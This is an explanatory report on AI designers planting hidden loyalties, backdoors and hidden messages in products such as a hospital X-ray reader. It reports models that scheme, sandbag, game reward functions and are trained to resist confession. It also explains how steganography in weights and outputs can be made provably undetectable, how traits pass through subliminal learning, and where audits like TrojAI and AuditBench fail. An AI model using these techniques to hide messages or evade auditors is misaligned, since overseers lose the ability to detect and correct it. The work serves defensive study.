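A standing bias doesn't need anyone to hold a key. If it changes one answer in a thousand, it changes about 219,000 over the ten years. The hospital's test would probably miss a rise in the error rate from, say, 5.0% to 5.1%. About 190,000 images with known diagnoses would be enough to tell the two rates apart, and the system reads that many in just over three days across all the hospitals. But nobody knows that a reader without the bias would have had an error rate of 5.0%. Comparing makes of scanner wouldn't settle the matter either, because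 some scanners really do produce worse images.

The hospital's purchasing agent could do more varied damage if it had an objective, but the damage would still fall far short of the disasters that most worry people who study secret loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a loyal AI becomes capable of catastrophic harm when it can automate AI research, persuade people with superhuman skill or control physical systems on a meaningful scale. An agent that buys gloves and books scans doesn't need any of these abilities.

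A product that works on other AI systems is an exception, even if its task is very narrow. Kwon and colleagues cite research by Bowers and colleagues in which just 32 poisoned training examples planted a backdoor in a classifier that guards a language model against misuse. The classifier lost so little of its general resistance to attack that human testers might not have noticed. Such a classifier may only allow or block messages, but its trigger gives access to whatever the guarded model can do.

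Tools that select training data or review code for new models could also carry influence into later systems. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a loyal AI that wants lasting power has to affect its successors' data, design, weights or instructions, so defenders can concentrate their monitoring there. This monitoring is harder with an AI designer, because working on data and weights is its job. If the hospital orders a replacement reader from the same designer after ten years, the designer gets another chance to plant something, and the old reader doesn't need to pass anything on.

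### Several products from one designer

Drexler's case for safety through diversity is about highly capable AI systems that answer questions and check one another's answers. He accepts that each may have reasons to deceive people, but argues that they would struggle to do so together. Some propose answers and others criticise them, and a single honest critic can expose a deception. People can also give each system different information and restart it from a fixed state for each problem, so that it has no history of cooperation to build on.

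Drexler's argument rests on five conditions that make collusion difficult. The table compares them with the case in which one designer has built all the systems. Drexler doesn't discuss that case, so the second column is an inference from his conditions.

| Collusion is harder when | If one designer built every product |
|---|---|
| It needs many participants | Only the designer has to decide to plant anything |
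| One defector can spoil it | This still helps if someone else built at least one of the checkers |
| Participants have different histories and aims | The products can differ, but the same AI chose what to hide in them |
| Each makes single decisions that others mostly can't see | This still limits improvised cooperation, but not responses fixed in advance |
| They lack common knowledge of their situation | The designer may know what it put in each product, unless people keep the tasks apart |

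Drexler lists shared histories and objectives among the conditions that make collusion easier. A common designer can give its products both, even if they look different. The products don't need to be able to collude, because the designer can coordinate them before delivery.

Suppose the hospital uses two X-ray readers and sends a patient home only if both answer "do not refer". If each misses 5% of diseased patients and their errors are independent, both will miss about 1 in 400. In practice their errors would overlap somewhat, because some diseases are hard to see. If the same designer built both readers and gave them the same trigger, both will miss every diseased patient whose image contains it. In tests on ordinary images, the second reader would still appear to be an effective check on the first.

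One capable agent could also direct several simple products that have no goals of their own. For example, if the hospital's purchasing agent had a hidden objective, it could decide when to use the X-ray reader's backdoor, provided it also had the backdoor's signing key and access to the image files. No experiment described here has shown such a combination. Matsuoka found no publicly documented case, up to 5 August 2026, in which a dormant function in AI agents had led to coordinated damage.

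Matsuoka also calculates how harmful instructions might spread between two groups of agents. In this made-up example, the instructions would die out within either group alone. But when each group can also infect the other, the number of affected agents grows by a factor of about 1.09 per round. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.38. Drexler's advice to restart systems from a fixed state would help for the same reason, but it would not remove a function already in the weights.

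Keeping the designer's tasks apart would make coordination harder. A copy of the designer with no memory of earlier jobs wouldn't have the random numbers used to generate an earlier copy's signing key, though it might still choose the same date or event as a trigger. Drexler considered a related worry, that superintelligent systems might infer one another's existence and decide to collude without communicating. He replied that they would also infer the existence of different systems with opposing roles and see that deception was risky. That reply is much weaker if the copies can correctly infer that the same AI built everything.

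Hospitals could instead order the second reader from another company's AI. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* supports this kind of check because one person is unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in every company's models. It makes exceptions for an actor who can reach all the companies and for a company so far ahead that it has no peers, and says the second case is more likely than not. It also warns that if alignment is very hard, every company's AI may be misaligned. Even then, two misaligned designers wouldn't automatically share a goal or a key, so the second reader could still catch many of the first one's planted errors. The check would be less reliable if the two designers could predict each other's choices or exchange messages.

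## How can a built system carry hidden messages?

A built system can carry a hidden message wherever its designer, or the system itself, chooses between options that the specification treats as equal. The options might be the last digits of a weight, several good translations of a sentence, or the numbers in a training example. Hiding a message in such choices is called steganography, and a sender can combine it with cryptography. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) explains that cryptography makes a message unreadable, while steganography conceals that there is a message.

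A hidden message could supply something that a backdoor lacks. For example, a message inside the X-ray reader could carry the backdoor's signing key to a later copy of the designer that has no memory of the first job.

| Carrier | Sender | Receiver | What they must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The designer | Anyone with a copy of the weights, such as a later copy of the designer | Which digits to read and how to decode them |
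| Outputs | The product | Anyone who sees the answers, such as another product | A numbering of the equivalent answers and a way to decode it |
| Training data | The designer or product that generates the data | A model that trains on the data | Usually the same starting weights |

A message in weights or outputs needs a receiver that decodes it, but a message in training data can work without being decoded, because training changes the receiving model directly.

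### How much a message can hold

If the designer uses only the last binary digit of each of the X-ray reader's 10 million weights, the message can be 10 million bits long:

10,000,000 bits / 8 = 1,250,000 bytes = 1.25 megabytes

That is enough for a novel of about 200,000 words. A signing key might need only 32 bytes.

Real networks may have far more room. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on ten types of model, in which researchers overwrote between 19 and 27 of the 32 bits in each weight without reducing performance. If the same were true of the X-ray reader, between 24 and 34 of its 40 megabytes would be available to store other data.

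The amount of hidden information an output can carry depends on how many answers are equally acceptable. A choice among N such answers carries log₂ N bits. If a system that translates contracts has 16 equally good wordings for each sentence, each choice carries 4 bits, so 1,000 sentences carry 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. A 32-byte key would take 64 sentences.

The X-ray reader has much less freedom, because usually only one of its two answers is right. Suppose a hospital sends it 200 images a day and either answer would be acceptable for 1 in 100. The reader could send two bits a day, or about 90 bytes a year. If it also displayed a confidence score whose last two decimal digits nobody relied on, those digits could carry about 166 bytes a day.

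### When nobody can detect the message

A message is provably undetectable if the outputs that carry it follow exactly the same probability distribution as honest outputs. Suppose an honest translator picks at random among the 16 wordings, with equal chances. A dishonest one first encrypts its message. For each message bit m, it takes a secret random bit k, which the receiver also has, and computes

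c = m ⊕ k

The result c is 0 if m and k are the same and 1 if they differ. Since k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is c, whatever m is. Four such bits select one of the 16 wordings, and every wording is as likely as it would be from an honest translator, so even an auditor with unlimited computing time can only guess. The receiver, who knows k, can recover m.

This scheme needs a secret key as long as the message, and the sender can use each bit of the key only once. A shorter key, stretched by cryptography, would protect the message only from auditors with limited computing time.

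The same argument applies to weights when the honest distribution is known. In the frozen first layers described earlier, honest weights are random draws from a bell curve. A designer could replace the random numbers that produce those draws with encrypted bits. The hidden message can leave no trace in the weights. The backdoors in such layers changed the distribution slightly because they required weights with a special property, but a message can be encoded without that property.

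Honest choices are often uneven. If an honest translator uses one wording half the time and the other fifteen equally for the rest, a sender that used all 16 equally would eventually give itself away. It could match the honest frequencies, but each choice would then carry fewer bits on average:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≈ 2.95 bits

Here pᵢ is the chance of wording i. A thousand sentences would carry about 369 bytes instead of 500. If the honest translator always used the same wording, any other wording would be evidence of tampering, and the undetectable capacity would be zero.

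As with backdoors, this kind of proof doesn't apply to most trained systems, because nobody knows the honest distribution. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* notes that classical definitions of steganography require this distribution, which isn't feasible to obtain for the written reasoning of language models. The paper proposes looking instead at how much more useful a text is to those who can decode it than to those who can't.

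### Why a capable overseer may miss it

Christiano described a related difficulty, the problem of informed oversight. An overseer who rewards an AI for good work may be able to judge most of the work but miss something the AI knows about it. For example, an overseer might want original art but be unable to tell it from plagiarism.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* reduces the problem to strings of bits. Let O be a one-way function, like those that digital signatures rely on. Suppose the AI is meant to produce a random string but should avoid any string of the form O(111x), made by putting 111 in front of a short string x and applying O. Even an overseer more intelligent than the AI can't distinguish a random string from O(111x) with a random x, because that would require reversing O.

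A hospital could be in the same position with its translator. Its lawyers might judge the accuracy and style of every translation perfectly, yet be unable to tell whether the choice among equivalent wordings was random or carried a message. Greater legal or linguistic skill wouldn't help, because they would lack the key needed to detect a message.

One proposed remedy is to show the overseer the AI's thought processes as well as its work. LessWrong's *informed oversight*, a copy of the same article, points out that the overseer would then have to understand how the AI thinks. Another proposed remedy is to have the AI make its choices in a provably random way. This would solve the string example but doesn't seem to generalise to problems that differ much from it.

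The *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* would have the agent train its own network to extract information from what the agent produces, then give the overseer a copy of that network as an explanation. The agent could choose to add noise to the copy, so the overseer would still depend on the agent's honesty. Researchers could use that choice to measure how honest the agent was.

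### Leaving less room for a message

People can destroy a message they haven't found by removing the choices that carry it. Rounding a system's weights does this. One common 16-bit number format rounds each 32-bit weight to its first 16 bits, so converting the X-ray reader to this format would erase the 1.25-megabyte message in the last digits of its weights.

A designer that expected the conversion could hide its message in higher digits. If 19 to 27 bits of each weight are free, removing 16 of them still leaves 3 to 11. To remove the message by rounding, the hospital would have to keep going until any further rounding would make the diagnoses worse. Retraining would also disturb a message, but the designer can still convey information through its choice of which reader to deliver. If fifty readers pass every test, picking one of them conveys log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits, which is too little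 for a key but enough to answer five yes-or-no questions.

A separate program could replace each output with a single canonical version, such as the alphabetically first of the 16 wordings. With only one possible wording, the choice carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This is easy for diagnostic codes but harder for translations, because someone has to decide which wordings are equivalent. If the program sorted the 16 wordings into two groups of eight and kept one version for each group, the translator could still choose between the groups, which would carry one bit per sentence. A thousand sentences would then carry 125 bytes, enough for three 32-byte keys.

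### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* points out that text can carry information people can't see, even if the system isn't trying to hide anything. The clearest evidence is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025.

In their main experiment, the researchers make a "teacher" by telling a language model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", by training it a little further on the remaining lists. The researchers never give the student the instruction about owls, but when they ask for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than before.

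The effect can occur without any intent to send a message, since it appears even in networks far too simple to intend anything. The teacher's instruction typically also told it to fill its answers with love for the animal, which might suggest intent. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also got the effect without such an instruction, from teachers they had trained to have the preference.

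*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) repeats one such experiment from the original study. Each network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no purpose. A teacher network learns to read digits. A student network starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained only on images of random noise, with no digits or labels, to copy the teacher's three extra outputs. Afterwards the student reads 54.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

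### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains much of this. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let L be the loss that measures how badly a network does the teacher's task. The teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by

Δ_T = −ε∇L(θ₀)

where ε is a small positive number and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The student then learns to copy the teacher's outputs on some input, which can be anything. Let J be the table that shows how much each output for that input changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. A small step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

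Δ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔ_T

where η is another small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) states that a small enough step can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's loss. This holds even when the input is noise or lists of numbers. If the student started from different weights than the teacher, its J would differ, the product would no longer be a square, and the guarantee would fail.

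The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeated the digit experiment and found that about 78% of the student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit reading. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It was still enough to produce an average accuracy of 55%, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

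The teacher must also stay fairly close to the shared starting point. When Chauhan and Shah increased the size of the teacher's training steps from 0.001 to 0.01, the teacher still read 94.8% of digits correctly, but the student's accuracy fell from 49.9% to 10.4%. The three extra outputs contained almost as much information about the digits as before, but the student could no longer use it because the two networks had grown too different.

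Cloud and colleagues found the same dependence in language models. A preference passed between models built from the same original model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues' explanation is that an instruction such as "you love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal values. The shift makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to write those numbers acquires a similar shift, and so the same preference. In a different model, the shift that favours cats would affect the numbers differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this view, since adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened the effect.

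A preference can sometimes pass from one model family to another, though weakly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. The researchers ran each setting only once.

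The Phantom Transfer experiment described earlier passed preferences between model families more easily, but its data probably contained ordinary hints. In a version about Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found that about 1 in 200 filtered answers contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". A different AI judge rejected about half of the answers with such words but only 2% of the rest.

These results suggest that the hospital's X-ray reader is unlikely to inherit the designer's traits this way if it starts from random weights, because it then shares no starting point with the designer, which is a language model. A purchasing agent is at greater risk if the designer makes it by fine-tuning a copy of the designer's own base model on text the designer wrote. Starting from another company's model would reduce that risk. A replacement X-ray reader could also inherit traits from the old one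 if both started from the same weights and the new one learned to copy the old one's scores.

### Is the effect an artefact?

In 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the part of the data that carries the trait. They compared teachers with different preferences and found a few positions where the teachers would write different next tokens. Hiding these "divergence tokens" from training removed most of the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026). An earlier theory was that particular numbers are tied to particular animals, such as 087 to owls. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi's team found that the effect persisted without such numbers.

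A stronger challenge came in June 2026 from Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It keeps each original table of weights W₀ fixed and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow tables, α scales the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, rank 1 means training 2,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning changes all one million weights.

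Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and strongest in between. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. At rank 32, a student model whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when this instruction was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left it out. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context, and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

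In November, Feng and colleagues disputed the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and rank 1 transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective.

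This shows that LoRA isn't necessary. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change to the model. Limits on training, or a lot of varied data, favour simple changes over memorising individual lists. A developer who used LoRA to keep fine-tuning from altering a model too much could therefore make this kind of inheritance more likely.

However, their main results are close to a best case for transfer, because they report the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. When they chose the rate that best predicted unseen lists, which is closer to what a developer would do, students of owl-loving and dog-loving teachers acquired little of the preference at any rank. They also used the same standing instruction in training and testing, so their results don't contradict Nief and colleagues on context. The effect doesn't require LoRA, but it depends heavily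 on how developers train and use the student.

### What else can pass this way

The hospital would be more concerned about a backdoor than a harmless love of owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Its student, trained only on about 90,000 lists of numbers, responded in French to 23.5% of questions with female names and none with male names. For female names that hadn't appeared in the teacher's training, the figure was 20.2%.

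In another test, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. When a teacher was trained to count letters, training a student on its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

The backdoor and chess students received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each step, in addition to the written numbers. In another experiment, on a difficult prediction task, a student given these probabilities learned part of the skill, while one trained only on the written text learned just the format of the answers. A customer who receives only finished text is therefore less exposed, though the letter-counting student learned from text alone. The French rule is also much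 simpler than a signature check, and there is no evidence that a cryptographic backdoor would pass from teacher to student this way.

A student model can also pick up the topic of its teacher's trait but little of the attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude passed more clearly when the topic was the colour crimson. If a designer favoured one medical supplier, its purchasing agent might consider that supplier more often without favouring it, although this could be enough to affect orders.

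A trait that passes from one model to another can persist for a long time. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed one trait through ten generations of student models with the same base model. An internal measure of the trait fell only slowly between the eighth generation and the tenth, from 0.587 to 0.575. The trait could also remain in a model without showing in its behaviour, so a company that trained each product on the previous one's outputs might not notice it.

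Removing suspicious words from the data doesn't help when the data are only numbers. *A balloon effect* (2026) tried a stricter remedy, similar to a canonical answer. It took teachers with different favourite animals, such as ravens and snails, and forced nearly all their numbers to follow a fixed schedule. The teachers could still vary the commas, spacing and length of the list. Their answers became identical in 92% to 93% of cases, but the students still differed according to their teacher, now in the opposite direction. A wider ban reduced the transfer to 26% of its original strength.

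The only certain way to keep anything about the teacher from reaching the student would be to make the written data identical, character for character, whichever teacher produced them, and to give the student nothing else. But such data would contain none of the designer's own choices, which are often why people asked it to write the data.

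## What have audits of models with planted behaviour found?

Auditors have found many planted backdoors and some hidden objectives, most reliably when they already had examples of what they were looking for. In these tests, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it, often with a program written for the purpose. Results range from nearly perfect detection in some small classifiers to no detection of a narrow loyalty in a language model.

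### TrojAI's backdoored classifiers

The largest test was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test team trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors, also called trojans, in about half of them. Most of the models were specialised systems, such as image classifiers, malware detectors and game-playing agents, but the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

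The competitors were much like a hospital that buys an X-ray reader without seeing how the supplier trained it. In each round, they received some models labelled clean or backdoored and used them to develop a detector, a program that examines a model and estimates the probability that it has a backdoor. The US standards institute NIST then ran each detector on models the competitors had never seen. The detectors could read every weight in these models and run them.

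The test team planted most image backdoors by altering the training data. It added a coloured polygon to some pictures of traffic signs and changed the labels, so the model learned to misread signs with the polygon. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter.

Competitors relied mainly on two methods. One, weight analysis, doesn't require running the model. It reduces each layer to a few summary numbers, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and trains a second classifier to tell the numbers of clean models from those of backdoored ones. For example, if a trigger sends every picture to one class, the last layer has to map an unusually wide range of features to that class, so the weights leading to it often have an unusually large sum.

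Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. In a simple version for images, the program picks a target answer t and looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to cover, and a pattern p to put there. It chooses them to minimise

average of ℓ(h((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the model h gives the answer t to the patched images, and the second is small when the patch covers few pixels. The number λ sets the balance between the two. If a tiny patch turns nearly every image into t, the model probably has a backdoor. The auditor also gets a patch to try out, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

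Reese and colleagues score detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best score they report for each method in several rounds.

| Type of model and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
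| Image classifiers, June 2020 | Not reported | 0.91 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 0.97 | Not reported |
| Malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not reported | 1.00 |

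In the two rounds with object detectors, which locate and name things in a picture, weight analysis did worse when the models were more varied. The first round used two network designs and one collection of images, which made the task easy for a classifier trained on labelled examples. The second used several designs and collections. Weight analysis scored 0.96 in the first round and 0.75 in the second, while trigger inversion, which depends less on having seen similar models, scored 0.96 and 0.93.

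The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it seems, because the round had only 12 test models and the triggers were fixed phrases that the models had nearly memorised. Given the first word of a trigger such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", a backdoored model would complete the phrase, and the test team itself considered this very easy to detect.

The winning program, BAIT, also did well in a larger test, with an average score of 0.98 across 125 language models. It tries each possible first word of a planted response and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. This works when the planted response is a fixed text, but a model with a hidden objective may produce different words each time. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can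 be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

### False alarms

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A detector can mistake a clean model's consistent errors for a backdoor. Many clean models also have adversarial examples, so trigger inversion may find a small patch that fools the model but that nobody planted. The test team tried to reduce both problems by making its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, but a hospital can't assume that every clean product it tests will be as accurate and resistant.

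In the object detectors, the success rates of patches on clean and backdoored models could overlap. A patch optimised against a clean model could change more than 50% of its answers. In a backdoored model that responded only to one exact pattern, the search often found only an approximation of the trigger, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. An auditor could not tell from a 60% success rate alone whether a model was backdoored.

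One team developed a way to discard some of the false alarms. Its program finds which internal features distinguish two classes in ordinary images, then checks whether the suspicious patch merely adds those features. If so, the patch exploits a real difference between the classes and is probably not a planted trigger. This check improved the overall accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

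A ROC-AUC score doesn't determine how many false alarms a detector will raise, because that depends on the suspicion score at which the auditor rejects a model. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 could catch about 79% of backdoored models while rejecting 10% of clean ones. If the hospital were willing to reject only 1% of clean models, the detector would catch about 40% of backdoored ones.

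The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how many models have one. In TrojAI about half did. If only 10 of 1,000 readers on the market had a backdoor, the detector with 10% false alarms would flag about 8 of those and 99 clean ones, so about 1 in 13 flagged readers would have a backdoor. A hospital could still reject every flagged reader if it had plenty of alternatives, but it couldn't treat a flag as proof that the designer was misaligned.

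### Detectors that met unfamiliar backdoors

The test team also checked whether detectors had learned to recognise backdoors in general. It ran each detector submitted in three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. The task was the same in every round, so moving between rounds was a fairly mild change.

Many detectors did much worse on models from rounds other than their own. In the December round, one team's detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August and February. SRI International's detectors were slightly less accurate on the December models but did a little better on the other rounds. A team that included Purdue University had December detectors that also worked on the August models, but none that worked well on the February ones. By February, some of its detectors worked well on two of the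 rounds and fairly well on the third, so experience with more rounds did help.

Some results were more encouraging. SRI built a detector for agents that move through a simple maze containing lava. It examines how each part of the agent's view affects its choice of action and its estimate of how good its situation is, since a backdoored agent may fail to treat lava as bad. The detector scored 0.99 in its original round and 0.98, without adjustment, in a later round with randomised mazes. In a separate experiment on 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing, a detector that analyses weights scored up to 0.99 when the triggers in its test models differed from those in its training examples.

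In both cases, the same people made the training and test models in similar ways. A designer that wanted to avoid detection would have no reason to use a familiar method. One TrojAI team studied why trigger inversion works and used what it learned to make backdoors that trigger inversion misses. The signature backdoor described earlier also doesn't fit trigger inversion's assumptions, because every image needs a different trigger.

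TrojAI left out backdoors that add a component to the network. The test team reasoned that a buyer can compare the product's structure with well-known designs and ask the supplier to justify any differences. This check is useful for a hospital and probably takes little effort, but it won't find anything hidden in the values of the weights.

### A hidden objective and four blind teams

Audits of language models have mostly looked for persistent habits and preferences. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in automated scoring, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, without revealing what they had planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted objective.

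Auditors' tools made a difference. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into many separate features that people can try to interpret, could help recover the objective. They also report that asking the model about the objective never worked under realistic conditions. In another blind game, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, some models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities, and teams that could only query the models could not identify which ones.

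All four audits examined the same model with the same objective, so three successes are weak evidence of how often such audits succeed in general. Repeating the game is difficult because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Researchers have therefore turned to AI auditors, which can start each audit without knowing the answer.

### AuditBench and automated auditors

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are harmless, such as constant flattery. Others resemble the hidden influence a designer might want. Some versions subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, some add encoded messages about AI welfare to their output when the task looks like writing training data, and some insert weaknesses into the reward functions, or scoring rules, that they write for training other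 AI systems.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that the model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. In each run, it could chat with the model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

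| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
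| Shifting the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many different prompts and collected the replies. Without this helper, the auditor often failed to use its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

Some tools helped auditors find behaviours that they nearly always missed with ordinary chat. One model became sceptical of regulation only when a user discussed specific AI laws. The auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance, so the auditor knew what to ask about. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. No tool that read the models' internals helped auditors find this behaviour, but making the models write the user's messages did, because they invented users who worked at Anthropic.

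More evidence didn't always help the auditor identify the planted behaviour. One such behaviour was cheating on impossible coding problems by writing programs that stored the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Shifting models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, so the auditor wasted time on false leads.

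The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. They trained some on invented documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with the weaker method, compared with 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with the stronger method. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

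The training against confession is the closest the benchmark comes to a designer that prepares for an audit. It used an automated program to try to extract admissions, then taught the model not to give them. A designer that knew the auditor's tools could train a model against each one in the same way, but it would have to predict which tools the auditor would use, and the auditor could keep some secret.

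AuditBench doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model, because every model it tested had a planted behaviour. A run could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, and the same procedure would still produce ten guesses about a clean model. The original Llama model also had quirks, so a guess that counted as wrong might describe a real problem that nobody had planted. A hospital that wanted to use this auditor on its purchasing agent would need a second step to confirm or dismiss each guess.

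### When the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect

Lamerton and Roger did include untrained models for comparison. Besides the automated conversations described earlier, they tried five fixed techniques on their models that were secretly loyal to a politician. These included asking direct questions, writing the start of the model's answer, and making the model write the user's messages. They collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. They then checked by hand every answer that an AI judge flagged.

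The techniques found nothing when the auditor knew only that a hidden objective or a secret loyalty was possible, or when the auditor knew the situation that activated the loyalty but not whom it favoured. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 5 of 30 answers (17%). The techniques produced no confirmed detections on the untrained models at any level of knowledge, so they raised no false alarms.

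Knowing the name also creates a risk of finding what one expects. The researchers gave the auditor both the name and the activating situation, then repeated the audit of one loyal model with four other politicians' names. Apparent evidence of loyalty turned up in 18% of answers for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor who tested only one politician would need a comparison like this to interpret the 18%. *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026) also warns that what an automated auditor can elicit from a model may depend on the context it receives.

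Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated random samples of the training conversations for signs of trouble. It could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although less precisely than at higher shares. This helps a company worried about outsiders tampering with its data, but an AI designer might write the data itself. The hospital would also have to know that it had received the same data the designer used.

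### How an AI designer's product differs from a test model

In most of these tests, auditors had good reason to expect a planted behaviour. About half of the models given to TrojAI's detectors had backdoors, and every model given to the AuditBench auditor had a planted behaviour. A hospital would usually have no such reason to expect one, and it would have to decide when to stop looking.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026) describes a test that came closer to this uncertainty. A researcher carried out AI safety projects either honestly or with deliberate sabotage. Auditors then examined the record of one run without knowing which kind it was and, as the paper's title indicates, struggled to catch the sabotage. They were examining a record of research rather than looking for a function in a finished model, but a hospital that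 inspected the designer's work logs would have a similar task.

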